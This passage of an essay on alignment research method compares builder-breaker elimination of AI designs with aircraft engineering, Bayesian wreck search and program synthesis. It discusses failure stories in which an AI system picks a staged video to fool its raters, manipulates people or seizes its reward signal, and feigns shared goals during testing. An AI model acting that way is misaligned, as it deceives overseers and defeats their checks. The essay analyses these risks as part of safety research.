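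Alignment has some of these features. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argued that most researchers avoid the hard parts of the problem. One commenter replied that theorists very often disagree about what the hard parts are. The commenter said that the lists of core problems Wentworth recommended were all different, and that Christiano had written 27 points of disagreement with one of them.

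New discoveries also change the test. When Dung and Mai compared alignment methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2026), one danger they considered was the broad misalignment that can follow training on insecure code. Researchers first described that effect in 2025, so the same comparison two years earlier would probably have left it out.

A counterexample may not rule out a design permanently if the requirements change. Suppose researchers reject a design because it doubles the cost of a system, and governments later require every developer to pay that much. The design then becomes a candidate again. A design that passed earlier tests can also fail a new requirement.

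Christiano admits that the problem he is working on is "incredibly imprecise", but he thinks a precise problem lies behind it. He compares alignment to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret. They gradually turned these stories into definitions such as semantic security. Roughly, this requires that an eavesdropper with limited computing power can learn nothing about a message from its encrypted form, except perhaps its length. With such definitions, cryptographers could prove things about their designs.

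The comparison is encouraging, but Christiano also points out where it fails. A theorist can specify every point and line of a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, but nobody can fully specify a story about the world. Alignment may be a wicked problem now and become tamer as researchers agree on definitions. But the argument over what counts as fair will probably remain, because it concerns what people want from AI systems as well as how to build them.

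### Combinations of failed designs

Even with a fixed list and a fixed test, finding a counterexample to each design doesn't show that several would fail together. A burglar alarm can't catch a burglar, and neither can a sleeping guard, but the alarm can wake the guard. Testing thirty designs individually leaves more than a billion combinations untested, including 435 pairs.

Suppose that either of two designs, *A* and *B*, is enough to prevent harm when it works, and that neither interferes with the other. Together they then fail only in circumstances where both fail. A counterexample to each design shows that each fails in some circumstances, but there may be none in which both fail. In that case the combination meets even the worst-case standard, although neither design meets it alone.

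*Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* (Nardo, 2022) proposed a research programme for combining alignment methods. Researchers would list the known methods, write each one as a separate piece of code, and study how to connect them. One example combines four methods. The AI system runs on an isolated computer and can send only a kilobyte of plain text. It picks at random from the top-scoring 1 per cent of actions, because the best-scoring action is most likely to exploit a flaw in the score. The score includes a penalty for large effects on the world. People also translate the system's internal workings into a form they can inspect.

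Nardo suspected that this system would be safer than one using any of the four methods alone, but did not claim that it would work. A system is easy to make safe if it can do almost nothing, so the open question is whether combining the methods gives a better balance of safety and usefulness than any one of them does.

Wentworth raised the main objection in a comment under Nardo's post. He wrote that most alignment ideas fail in roughly the same cases and for roughly the same reasons. If so, *F*(*A*) and *F*(*B*) are mostly the same, and adding *B* to *A* helps little.

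Another commenter answered that a well-made combination keeps the safety guarantees of all its parts, and that it can include any single method that works. But adding to a design can stop it from working. For example, an isolated computer no longer isolates a system if another method connects it to the internet. A combination can include any method that works, but that doesn't help researchers who have only methods that fail.

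Wentworth resumed the dispute two years later in *The Field of AI Alignment*, where he imagined two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same time on debate, produces some small results and keeps his funding. Wentworth thinks that Bob has made no progress on any problem likely to matter, but that the field rewards him because his results are easy to see.

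One comment on Wentworth's essay called this massively overconfident. The commenter agreed that a strong theoretical argument can sometimes rule out a whole class of solutions, but denied that anyone had such an argument against debate or eliciting latent knowledge. The commenter thought the objections to each method alone did not show that it was useless as part of a combination, and would have given up on both methods if they had.

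The staged-video story can help to decide when such an argument does cover combinations. Suppose that developers use three different rating systems, each of which sees only the predicted video *v*(*a*) of a plan *a*. They combine the ratings by some rule *g*:

*g*(*R*₁(*v*(*a*)), *R*₂(*v*(*a*)), *R*₃(*v*(*a*)))

Two plans with identical videos still get identical scores, whatever the three ratings are and however *g* combines them. Adding a fourth system of the same kind won't change this. A check on something other than the video, such as the predictive model's internal activity, could distinguish the two plans. The counterexample therefore also applies to any combination that keeps the feature that caused the failure.

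Dung and Mai tried to find out how widely methods share such weaknesses. They considered what safety engineers call defence in depth, which uses several protections so that one can work when another fails. Suppose ten protections each fail 10 per cent of the time. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰) if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together.

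The lower figure suits parts that wear out at different times, but it suits a planning system less well because such a system does not choose plans at random. If a single plan gets past all ten checks and scores highly, a thorough enough search will find and select it.

Dung and Mai assessed seven methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail. Besides training on human feedback, debate and iterated amplification, they included:

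- training on AI feedback, in which another model rates the outputs according to written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model;
- representation engineering, in which developers find and adjust the internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty;
- Scientist AI, a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

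Their verdicts imply very different results for different combinations:

| Methods combined | Conditions in which all of them may fail |
|---|---|
| Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation | Extreme or sudden gains in capability; early deception; broad misalignment after narrow training; judging a task is no easier than doing it; safe behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations |
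| Debate and representation engineering | Safe behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations |
| Scientist AI and representation engineering | None |

On this assessment, Wentworth is close to right about the three methods that are easiest to apply today, since they share five weaknesses. He is less right about debate and representation engineering, which Dung and Mai recommend trying to combine.

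The bottom row looks better than it is. Scientist AI's one definite weakness is that developers may be unwilling to adopt it, because its systems would probably be less capable than ordinary ones. Adding a method that developers would readily adopt doesn't remove this weakness. A second method can catch what the first one misses, but developers have to accept the combined drawbacks of both. Dung and Mai also point out that methods may be incompatible, and that it would take substantial research to find out whether Scientist AI is compatible with ordinary training.

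They call their analysis exploratory, and some of its entries are doubtful. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or to collusion between AI systems, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The entries are also too coarse to prove that one counterexample would defeat two methods, because both methods can be vulnerable to deception and still fail against different deceptive systems. To prove that one would, a breaker would need to describe a single case in enough detail to check that each method fails in it.

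### Variation and selection in aircraft design

Engineers routinely discard options, and many have arrived at working designs. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian of technology, tried to explain this success as the result of variation and selection, an idea he took from the psychologist Donald Campbell. In his account, engineers produce variants without being able to foresee which will succeed, then choose among them through calculation, model tests and use. Such accounts are common in the study of technology. Brey (2008) notes that some follow biological evolution closely and others borrow its concepts loosely.

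Vincenti's best-known example of the process is landing gear. By about 1930, aircraft were fast enough for the drag on their wheels to matter. Some designers left the wheels exposed, some enclosed them in streamlined covers, and some made them fold into the wings or body. Folding wheels reduced drag but added weight, expense and machinery that could break. The Boston Fed article says it took about a decade to winnow these variants. Designers came to agree, on grounds of speed, cost and maintenance, that aircraft flying faster than 200 to 250 miles per hour should have retractable gear.

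Jack Northrop kept the streamlined covers longer than most. The engineer John Lienhard, drawing on Vincenti's study, describes the covers as a useless middle ground but denies that Northrop simply held out too long. Lienhard argues that people had to develop fixed wheels as far as they could before they could be sure that folding ones were better.

Northrop's aircraft flew well with covered wheels, and nobody found a counterexample showing that the design didn't work. Designers were choosing the best of several working options for a given speed, which is why many slow aircraft still have fixed wheels. An alignment researcher who breaks one design after another is looking for a first design that works, and the landing-gear case doesn't show that elimination can produce one.

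Known constraints can eliminate designs much faster than trials. Vincenti, in *The Technical Shaping of Technology*, used Thomas Edison's electric lighting system to show how real-world constraints limit engineers' choices. One of them was the price of copper. A lamp that uses power *P* and has resistance *R* draws a current *I* for which *I*² = *P*/*R*. Wires with resistance *r* then waste this much power as heat:

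*I*²*r* = *Pr*/*R*

Raising the lamp's resistance from 1 ohm to 100 would let Edison use wires with a hundred times the resistance, and so a hundredth of the copper, without wasting more power. With low-resistance lamps, the copper needed to light a whole district from one power station would therefore have cost too much, whatever the filaments were made of. This argument covers a family of designs, as Christiano's staged-video story does, but its premises were the laws of electricity and the price of copper, which anyone could look up.

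Engineers have sometimes also had to work out what counts as success. Another chapter of Vincenti's book describes how American engineers turned pilots' opinions about how an aircraft handled into measurable requirements, such as how hard a pilot should have to pull on the stick to produce a given acceleration. So a vague standard can be made precise, although in this case it took from 1918 to 1943 and a great many test flights.

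### Set-based design at Toyota

Allen Ward, Jeffrey Liker and colleagues described a more deliberate form of elimination in *The Second Toyota Paradox* (1995). Most carmakers they studied chose one design early and then modified it until every department could accept it. A change that satisfied the body engineers could create a problem for the engine engineers, and their fix could create a problem for someone else. Toyota's departments instead shared the ranges of options they were considering and gradually narrowed them as they learned which options were infeasible. Ward and his colleagues called this set-based design. It is like scheduling a meeting by asking everyone when they are free, instead of suggesting one time after another.

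Suppose the stylists will accept a bonnet between 90 and 110 centimetres high. The engine needs at least 98 centimetres, and the driver can't see the road properly over anything higher than 104. Only heights from 98 to 104 centimetres remain. The departments have ruled out infinitely many heights without building any of them, and they won't have to reconsider those heights as long as their limits are right.

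Builder-breaker resembles the ordinary carmakers' method more than Toyota's, since the builder repairs or replaces one design at a time. To work as Toyota did, researchers would collect the requirements implied by all the failure stories and ask what could satisfy them together. Christiano partly does this by keeping what he calls a stable of strategies and failure stories in mind. He also expects some requirements to depend on measurements. For example, it matters a great deal whether a safe version of a training method costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as the ordinary version.

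The evidence for set-based design has the same weakness as Platt's evidence for strong inference. Ward and his colleagues described how Toyota worked, but Toyota differed from its competitors in many other ways that could explain its success. The logic of narrowing ranges, however, depends on whether the limits are known, not on Toyota's sales.

### What the engineers had

Toyota's engineers had sold millions of cars before anyone studied their method, so they knew that a working car was possible and could fall back on the previous model. In a discussion of this point under *My research methodology*, one commenter observed that most possible bridge designs would collapse, yet anyone could win money by betting that real bridges will stay up. Another replied that this depends on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stands, and that nobody could yet do the equivalent for alignment. Engineers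 with a standing bridge can change one part at a time and keep the changes that help. Alignment researchers can do this with today's systems, but they don't know whether a design that works on those will work on much more capable ones.

The years before the first powered flight in 1903 are a closer comparison, since nobody had a working aeroplane to improve. In *The Airplane and the Logic of Invention* (1992), the psychologist Gary Bradshaw compared the Wright brothers with their rivals. Many rivals built a complete machine, watched it fail and built a different one. The Wrights divided the problem into functions such as lift, control and propulsion, and worked on each separately. In 1901 they tested up to 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel. They also found that a standard figure engineers used to calculate lift was much too high.

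Testing features separately can take far fewer tests than testing complete designs. Suppose an aircraft has five features, with four options for each. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible aircraft, but only 20 options to test if each feature can be judged separately. Testing one wing also provides evidence about every aircraft that might use it. When a complete aircraft crashes, it is hard to tell which feature was at fault.

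The Wrights could do this because their tests were cheap and the functions were fairly separate. They also had birds and gliders as evidence that flight was possible. Alignment researchers can test parts of a design too, for instance by measuring how many planted dangers raters notice. But the staged-video failure arises from several parts together, so the system could choose the fake even if the predictive model, the raters and the search each did their job well. Wings also produce the same lift whether or not anyone is measuring it, whereas an AI system might pretend to share its developers' goals during a test and pursue different ones later. Dung and Mai cite tentative experimental evidence for this possibility.

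## How much one failure tells about the remaining designs

Researchers can learn from a failed alignment design about designs they have not examined, just as the Wright brothers' test of a wing applied to every aircraft that might use it. How much they learn depends on how likely the discarded designs were to include a solution, and on what those designs share with the remaining ones.

### Why counting failures measures nothing

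On a finite list of equally promising designs, each failure raises the share of working designs among those left. An infinite space has no such share, and discarding even thirty million designs leaves infinitely many.

The number of designs that one failure rules out also depends on how people divide them up. Developers can spend any share of their budget on human ratings, so if that method fails, a researcher could count one discarded design or, by treating each share as a separate design, infinitely many.

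If there are infinitely many possible designs, some have to be more likely than others to be the solution. Suppose they all had the same probability. If it were above zero, the probabilities would add up to more than 1, and if it were zero, there would be no chance that any of the designs is the solution.

How much a failure changes the outlook for the remaining designs depends on the probability that the discarded designs included a solution. Discarding a single design that had one chance in three of being a solution changes it a lot, far more than discarding a million designs that together had one chance in a thousand of including one.

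### The search for Air France flight 447

People who look for lost ships and aircraft face the same problem, and Bayesian search theory gives them a rule for it. They divide the area into cells and give each cell a probability of containing the object. Let *pᵢ* be the probability for cell *i*, and let *dᵢ* be the probability that a search would have found the object if it was there. After the search fails, the new probability for cell *i* is:

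*pᵢ*(1 − *dᵢ*) / Σⱼ *pⱼ*(1 − *dⱼ*)

The denominator is the probability that the whole search would fail. A cell that nobody searched has *d* = 0, so its probability rises. A thoroughly searched cell loses probability, but it keeps some unless the search was certain to succeed there.

Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard, and searches in 2009 and 2010 failed to find the wreck. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe using the rule to decide where to look next. They represented the possible crash sites with 75,000 points, all within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last reported position, because it could not have flown further. They then reduced each point's weight according to how well the earlier searches had covered it.

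In one of those searches, two ships had listened for the sound beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders. The analysts estimated that the ships had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres, and that each beacon had an 80 per cent chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed together, the chance of detecting at least one was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If they survived or failed independently, it was 0.92. The analysts chose 0.77, nearer the lower figure, and reduced the weight of every point the ships had covered to 0.23 (1 − 0.77) of its previous value.

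In April 2011, after a week of sonar searching, searchers found the wreck in the area the ships had already covered. When investigators later connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal. In a published discussion of the paper, the statistician A. H. Welsh (2014) pointed out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had assumed the covered area was empty. Bayes' rule only multiplies and rescales probabilities, so a cell with probability zero stays at zero whatever happens later.

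The analysts were even more cautious about the first six days, when aircraft and ships searched for floating debris and found none. They gave a 70 per cent probability that this search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. So a point where an effective search would certainly have found debris kept 70 per cent of its weight.

They also drew a second map that assumed both beacons had failed, and the wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map. In his reply to Welsh, Stone (2014) wrote that it would have been better to calculate the location and the state of the beacons together. The figures above show why. If the wreck was in the covered area and the beacons shared the same fate, the ships could have missed it in two ways:

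- The beacons were dead: 0.2.
- The beacons worked, but the ships failed to hear them: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

Dead beacons would therefore account for 0.2/0.28, or about 71 per cent, of such failures. A second pass with the same equipment would have had only about a 26 per cent chance of success, compared with 72 per cent for the first. Searching the area with sonar was much more useful because sonar does not need a beacon. Similarly, alignment researchers who search a family of designs again with the same ideas may repeat any mistake they made the first time.

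Stone and colleagues think that searchers could have found the wreck up to a year earlier if they had used a Bayesian approach in 2010. This is hard to establish from one case, because the successful search also used different information and equipment. Welsh adds that a Bayesian calculation accounts only for the uncertainties people choose to include.

### A failed search for a design

The rule also applies to a search for an alignment design, where each cell is a region of the space of designs. The wreck was certainly within the circle, but a working design may not exist, or it may be one that nobody has described. The calculation therefore needs a separate entry for each of these two possibilities.

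Suppose for now that there is at most one solution. Researchers search region *A* in a way that would find the solution 80 per cent of the time if it was there. This is a different figure from a breaker's detection rate, which concerns how often a flawed design gets caught. The search fails. The chance of that was 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76, so the researchers multiply the probability of *A* by 0.2 and divide everything by 0.76:

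| Where the solution is | Before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Region *A* | 0.3 | 0.079 |
| Region *B* | 0.2 | 0.263 |
| Designs nobody has described | 0.3 | 0.395 |
| Nowhere | 0.2 | 0.263 |

*B* has become more promising, but the probability that any solution exists has fallen from 0.8 to 0.737. Both changes occurred because the failure lowered the probability of *A*, which raised the probability of every other entry, including "nowhere", by the same proportion.

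The calculation uses the 0.24 chance that the search would find the solution, not the number of designs the researchers tried in *A*. If *A* had started with a probability of only 0.001, even a search that was certain to find any solution there would have raised the probability of *B* only from 0.2 to 0.2002.

The new figures also help researchers decide what to do next. Another search of *A*, by a fresh method that is just as good, would succeed with probability 0.079 × 0.8, or about 6 per cent. An equally good search of *B* would succeed with probability 0.263 × 0.8, or about 21 per cent. The solution is now most likely to be among the designs nobody has described, but researchers can't test those until somebody thinks of them. A failure in *A* is therefore some reason to spend more time on new ideas.

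All of this depends on the starting figures, which are much harder to justify for designs than for aircraft. Stone and colleagues had data on nine earlier accidents in which pilots lost control at cruising altitude, and records of where searchers had recovered bodies. Nobody has comparable data on which kinds of alignment design tend to work. The calculation is still useful for checking whether someone's opinions are consistent. If someone says that *A* was the best hope but that its failure has not changed how likely alignment is to succeed, they have to explain which other figure went up.

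### When several designs could work

The failure of *A* raised the chances of *B* because the example allowed only one solution. In reality, several designs could work, in which case the failure of one can raise, lower or not change the chances of another.

Suppose designs *A* and *B* each have a 0.45 chance of working, and *A* then definitely fails. If at most one of them can work, *B*'s chance rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If their outcomes are independent, it stays at 0.45.

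They might instead share a difficulty. Suppose that alignment is either easy or hard, with equal probability. If it is easy, each design works with probability 0.8. If it is hard, each works with probability 0.1. The chance for each design is then:

½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.45

*A* fails with probability 0.2 if the problem is easy and 0.9 if it is hard. After the failure, the probability that the problem is hard is:

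(½ × 0.9) / (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

The chance that *B* works is now 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.1, or about 0.23. *A*'s failure has roughly halved that chance, although nobody has looked at *B*.

| How *A* and *B* are related | Chance that at least one works, before *A* fails | Chance that *B* works, after *A* fails |
|---|---|---|
| At most one can work | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Independent | 0.70 | 0.45 |
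| Shared difficulty | 0.58 | 0.23 |

The overall prospects get worse in every row, even where *B* itself looks better than before. They worsen least when the designs are exclusive, as most accounts of learning by elimination assume.

In the case of shared difficulty, the first few failures lower the chance of success the most. If *B* fails as well, the chance that a third design works falls to about 0.13, and after a third failure the chance for a fourth is about 0.11. It never falls below 0.1, because that is the chance of success when the problem is hard. Even at 0.1, a researcher with twenty more designs would have an 88 per cent chance that at least one works. If "hard" instead means that no design works at all, the chance for the next design falls to 0.13 after one failure and 0.03 after two, and it approaches zero with further failures.

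Researchers rarely know which relation holds between two designs, but they can learn a lot about it by finding out why the first one failed. If *A* failed because of an odd flaw that was equally likely whether the problem was easy or hard, *B*'s chance stays at 0.45. If *A* failed because its raters saw only a video, *B*'s chance falls if its raters also see only a video, and falls much less if it checks something else. Two designs can also rely on opposite assumptions. One might work only if advanced systems represent the world in roughly human concepts, and the other only if they do not. Evidence against the first assumption would then count against the first design and in favour of the second.

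Much of the disagreement about failed alignment designs is over whether designs share the same underlying difficulty. John Wentworth claims that most alignment ideas fail for the same reasons. If he is right, each new failure should lower our hopes for the rest. Someone who thinks that each design has its own problems can see the same failures and remain as hopeful as before about the remaining designs.

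### How one failing input removes a family of programs

Computer scientists have automated a form of the builder-breaker game. In program synthesis, software searches for a program that meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do. One common method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. MIT's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* credits its key ideas to a 2006 paper by Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues. The method repeats three steps:

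1. A synthesiser proposes a program that gives the right answer on every input stored so far.
2. A verifier looks for an input on which that program gives a wrong answer. If there is none, the program is a solution.
3. Otherwise, the method stores the failing input and returns to the first step.

*Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Hu, Breck and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. The task is to write a program that returns the larger of two numbers, *x* and *y*, using only addition, *x*, *y*, 0 and 1. This allows infinitely many programs, such as *x* + 1 and *y* + *y* + *x*. Each computes *ax* + *by* + *c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are non-negative whole numbers.

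The method starts with the input (0, 1), for which the right answer is 1. The synthesiser proposes *x* + 1, which gives 1. The verifier finds that this program fails on (0, 0), where it gives 1 instead of 0. Suppose the synthesiser next proposes *x* + *y*. This passes both stored inputs but gives 2 instead of 1 on (1, 1). The next proposal is *y*, which passes all three but gives 0 instead of 1 on (1, 0). Each failing input restricts every later program:

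| Stored input | Right answer | What every program must now satisfy | Programs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | *b* + *c* = 1 | *ax* + *y* and *ax* + 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | *c* = 0 | *ax* + *y* |
| (1, 1) | 1 | *a* = 0 | *y* |
| (1, 0) | 1 | *a* = 1 | None |

Four inputs have ruled out infinitely many programs without anyone having to write most of them down. Hu and colleagues built a tool that can prove such results. It showed that 59 of 132 test problems had no solution, using one to nine inputs for each. Existing tools could not prove this for any of them.

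Some synthesisers rule out more programs after a failure by finding its cause. The system in *Program Synthesis using Conflict-Driven Learning* (2017) excludes other programs that would fail for the same reason. *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (2026) describes an algorithm that turns each counterexample into a restriction on how later programs may be written. In the example above, *x* and *y* are both zero on the input (0, 0), so a program's answer is the number of 1s it adds. The failure of *x* + 1 therefore supports a rule that no program containing a 1 can work. The synthesiser can apply this rule to a program's text without running the program.

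Allowing new operations can invalidate a restriction on a program's form, but not a restriction on its answers. If the programmer also allows subtraction, the rule against 1s no longer holds, because *x* + 1 − 1 gives the right answer on (0, 0). Any correct program still has to return 0 on that input.

The conclusion that no program works is just as fragile. If the programmer allows conditions, the program "if *x* is greater than *y*, return *x*; otherwise return *y*" gives the right answer on all four stored inputs. The earlier proof was correct, but it covered only programs made from addition. Similarly, in an open-ended space of designs, a new concept may provide a way around an argument that covered everything people could describe before.

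A counterexample doesn't always rule out many candidates. For example, a correct program might answer "no" to every input, while each of a thousand faulty programs wrongly answers "yes" to a single input, different for each program. Each failing input then rules out only one program, because the other 999 faulty programs answer it correctly. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) relates the number of counterexamples a search needs to the teaching dimension, which is roughly how many examples a teacher must show to single out any one member of a set. If every alignment design failed for a different reason, as these programs do, researchers would have to rule them out one by one.

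### When the search has to end

The search has to end if there are finitely many candidate programs. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains that every round excludes at least one candidate, and that each new candidate handles all the earlier counterexamples. A search through a thousand programs therefore takes at most a thousand rounds.

With infinitely many candidates, the search may never end. Suppose the task is to find a fixed number that is at least as large as every possible input. The synthesiser proposes 5, and the verifier answers with the input 6. The synthesiser then proposes 6, the verifier answers with 7, and so on. No number works for every input, but some number is large enough to pass any finite set of stored inputs, so the method never collects enough counterexamples to show that the task is impossible. Hu and colleagues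 prove that some unsolvable problems have this property, and they note that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a solution exists.

The search can also run forever when a solution exists. If the synthesiser may also propose the program that returns its input, the task has a solution, since every number is at least as large as itself. A synthesiser that works through all programs in order of length will find that program quickly, but one that always tries another fixed number never will. A builder who answers every counterexample with a slightly larger version of the same patch could be making this mistake, even though each version handles all the failures found so far.

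Better counterexamples do not necessarily remove this difficulty. Jha and Seshia (2014) proved in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that a verifier that always returns the smallest counterexample does not let the method solve any more problems than an ordinary verifier does, though it may save time. In their example, the task is to find a rectangle that extends one unit from the centre in each direction. Someone who knows that the centre is inside and learns that (0, 2) is outside has found the top edge. Learning that (0, 1,000) is outside leaves almost a thousand possible positions for it.

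### Constraints on alignment designs

Alignment researchers also turn failures into constraints on later designs. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski recommends keeping a growing list of recurring types of counterexample. His main example generalizes the problem of the reporter that imitates human belief. Any system taught through feedback may learn to model the feedback process and aim for good feedback, which could lead it to manipulate its raters or take over its reward signal.

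A robust plan has to show why systems trained in this way won't seize their reward signal. Demski does not claim that they necessarily will. He thinks a plan that relied on them seizing it would be about as hopeless as one that relied on them not seizing it.

A constraint learned from one failure can guide the next proposal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives feedback only on the situation it is in, so it can never observe anything that contradicts the hypothesis that the goal is whatever the reward signal reports. Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed letting people also give feedback on imagined situations, so that they could describe the system tampering with its signal and give that outcome a low score. Demski thinks this is significant progress, but it doesn't remove the whole family of counterexamples, because the system might instead manipulate the people judging the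 imagined situations.

TurnTrout, a commenter on the essay, objected that the game encourages researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". He thought that simple reinforcement learning might avoid this problem if a model first learned by imitation and had not come to represent its own training in detail. He suggested experiments on today's models to find out which training conditions would make a system model the feedback process. Demski replied that a builder can answer a counterexample with such an experiment, but he doubted that the results would carry over to much more capable models.

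The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate what a counterexample proves from what it predicts. Christiano's staged-video story proves mathematically that a design that scores plans only by their videos can't distinguish a real success from a perfect fake. Whether a system will find such a fake and carry it out depends on its abilities and training, and experiments may help to answer that question. Researchers can rely on the proof as a constraint on every later design. They should address the prediction for each new design, by argument or by testing, rather than use it to rule out the whole family.

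An improbable counterexample can still matter if it is easy to produce others like it because, as Demski points out, their combined probability may be too high to dismiss. For example, if a breaker could describe fifty independent ways for a design to fail, each with a 2 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 64 per cent. Patching only the one the breaker mentioned would barely reduce that chance.

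Constraints in program synthesis are reliable mainly because anyone can check them. The specification is exact, so running *x* + 1 on (0, 0) shows that the program is wrong, and the rule against 1s follows from the list of permitted operations. In alignment, the specification is informal and the failure is often described only in a story, so researchers must also confirm that the story is consistent, that it uses only features shared by every design they want to exclude, and that people still agree on what counts as failure.

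Jha and Seshia describe a method for synthesising programs without a complete specification. The synthesiser finds an input on which two of the remaining programs disagree, and someone says which answer is right. This seems well suited to alignment, since people can often judge a particular case even when they can't write down a general rule. But the method requires correct answers. If someone mistakenly tells the synthesiser that the larger of 0 and 1 is 0, every correct program fails on that stored input, and no later counterexample can bring one back. Raters make the same kind of mistake when they approve a staged video.

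## Designs wrongly discarded and flawed designs that survive

A researcher who eliminates designs can discard one that would have worked or keep one that is flawed. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski describes the builder/breaker game as cooperative because both players are mapping the same space. The builder is mainly responsible for protecting good designs from bad objections, and the breaker for stopping bad designs from passing.

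Wrongly discarding a design only wastes time if other designs would also work, but it loses the solution if that design was the only one that would. A flawed design that survives does little harm while it is only a proposal, but it may do a great deal once somebody relies on it.

### A failure story that was itself wrong

Paul Christiano came close to both mistakes with a single design, imitative generalisation, the search for a world model that people can understand. His failure story depends on how the search scores its candidates. Roughly, it looks for the model *M* with the highest value of:

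log P(*M*) + log P(data | *M*)

The first term is higher for simpler models, and the second is higher for models that predict the data well. Suppose *M* already contains every low-level fact needed to predict the video. Explaining how those facts relate to people and cameras might take another 1,000 bits, which would lower the first term by that amount without raising the second. The search therefore leaves the explanation out, even though people need it to tell whether someone has hacked the camera.

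His first version of the story was impossible, so it was not a good reason to discard the design. Clearing the design as soon as that version failed would also have been a mistake, because the problem returned in his revised version. In *My research methodology*, he accepts that more detail might expose another inconsistency, but says he has thought about the revised story enough to believe it could probably happen.

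Christiano also claims only that the story defeats the most obvious versions of the design. Versions of imitative generalisation differ in how they represent understandable models, how they search and how they measure simplicity. A version that gave credit for useful explanations would change the score above, and he would need a new story to defeat it.

### How plausible a story has to be

Rohin Shah, who supports the general method, asked Christiano when a failure story is compelling enough to justify looking for a new algorithm. Christiano replied by describing his low bar for such stories.

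The low bar doesn't fully explain when he gave up on designs. He said he could tell a story against iterated amplification almost from the beginning, except perhaps for a short period while he was writing up one version of it, but he kept working on it. Even in 2021 he did not think it was obvious that the approach must fail, and he said nobody had written up very clean arguments against it. Part of the trouble was that too many things might have been broken for him to give each one the attention it deserved.

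Another commenter ranked standards for accepting a design from lenient to strict. Under the most lenient, researchers accept a design once they can explain how it would work. Under the next, they look hard for failures and accept the design if failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome. Christiano's standard is to accept it only if they can't think of a plausible failure. A stricter standard is to reject it for any failure that is logically and physically possible, and the strictest is to also require an explicit argument for safety from concrete and very probable premises. Christiano saw no sharp line between plausible and possible failures. He expected the most plausible remaining failure story to become less plausible as designs improved.

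Whether Christiano's standard discards designs wrongly depends on what the design is for. If a design fails only in a consistent story that never comes true, Christiano is right to discard it for his purposes, but a developer who needs a design that works in the actual world loses a good option. Discarding a design because of an inconsistent story is a mistake for either purpose.

Critics also object that the neural networks in Christiano's stories are unrealistically simple, since real networks are unlikely to learn to simulate physics or deduce everything from a list of axioms. He answers that powerful models will probably take some steps that resemble deduction or simulation. He doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning, and he has not seen a proposal whose safety relies on complexity. These are reasons to use the stories as test cases,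 but they don't show that a design that fails in one of them would also fail in practice.

Demski thinks researchers can play the same game with probabilities. Suppose a builder assumes that at least one of several fair coins will land heads, and the breaker replies that they might all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is one in 1,024, which may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With billions of coins, the builder can ignore it. In this version, a breaker has to describe a failure that is likely enough to matter, and a builder can save a design by showing that the failure is too unlikely to matter.

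### Turner's objection and Demski's reply

The researcher Alex Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, objected that the game drives researchers into a contorted corner of the design space. If he is right, they may discard the most promising designs too early.

Turner's example was a network that developers train by imitation, then reward for approaching a diamond but not other objects. A breaker would object that the network might learn to care about the reward process instead of diamonds. He answered that if the first rewards strengthened motives connected with diamonds, those motives would guide the network's later behaviour, and a motive to seek reward for its own sake might never develop.

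Turner accepted that this argument might fail. He complained that people hear the breaker's objection and conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work, when he wanted them to ask which training conditions would make the objection true. Someone who had to choose a design tomorrow should use their current probabilities, but researchers who have time to run experiments don't have to treat their uncertainty as fixed.

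Demski answered that he thinks of the game as a heuristic search. Researchers make rough guesses about how promising each part of the space is, examine some parts in more detail and revise their guesses. A builder can reply to a counterexample with the kind of argument Turner gave, and researchers can return to a design that once looked unpromising if they get stuck elsewhere. Demski suspected that Turner had noticed a real bias, in which people treat counterexamples as decisive and forget to go back to the designs they set aside.

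Turner largely agreed about the rules. He said he had been criticising the game as he believed people usually play it, which he remembered imperfectly, and had not distinguished this from the ideal game. Neither of them offered more than personal experience as evidence of whether people follow the rules.

Demski and Turner still disagreed about the diamond example. Demski argued that a large enough network might contain, by chance, a small part that already aims at reward, so training would have to favour the good parts over that one. Turner replied that this argument works equally well against any loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), even a perfect one, and he took this as a reason to distrust it. Demski concluded instead that developers will probably need training methods that examine the inside of the network as well as its outputs.

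An argument that rules out every design could be an early sign that the task is impossible, or it could rule out too much. Researchers can test the argument by applying it to something known to work. If it would have ruled out a reliable system, it will also lead them to discard good designs. Alignment researchers can run this test only on today's systems.

### Recording why a design failed

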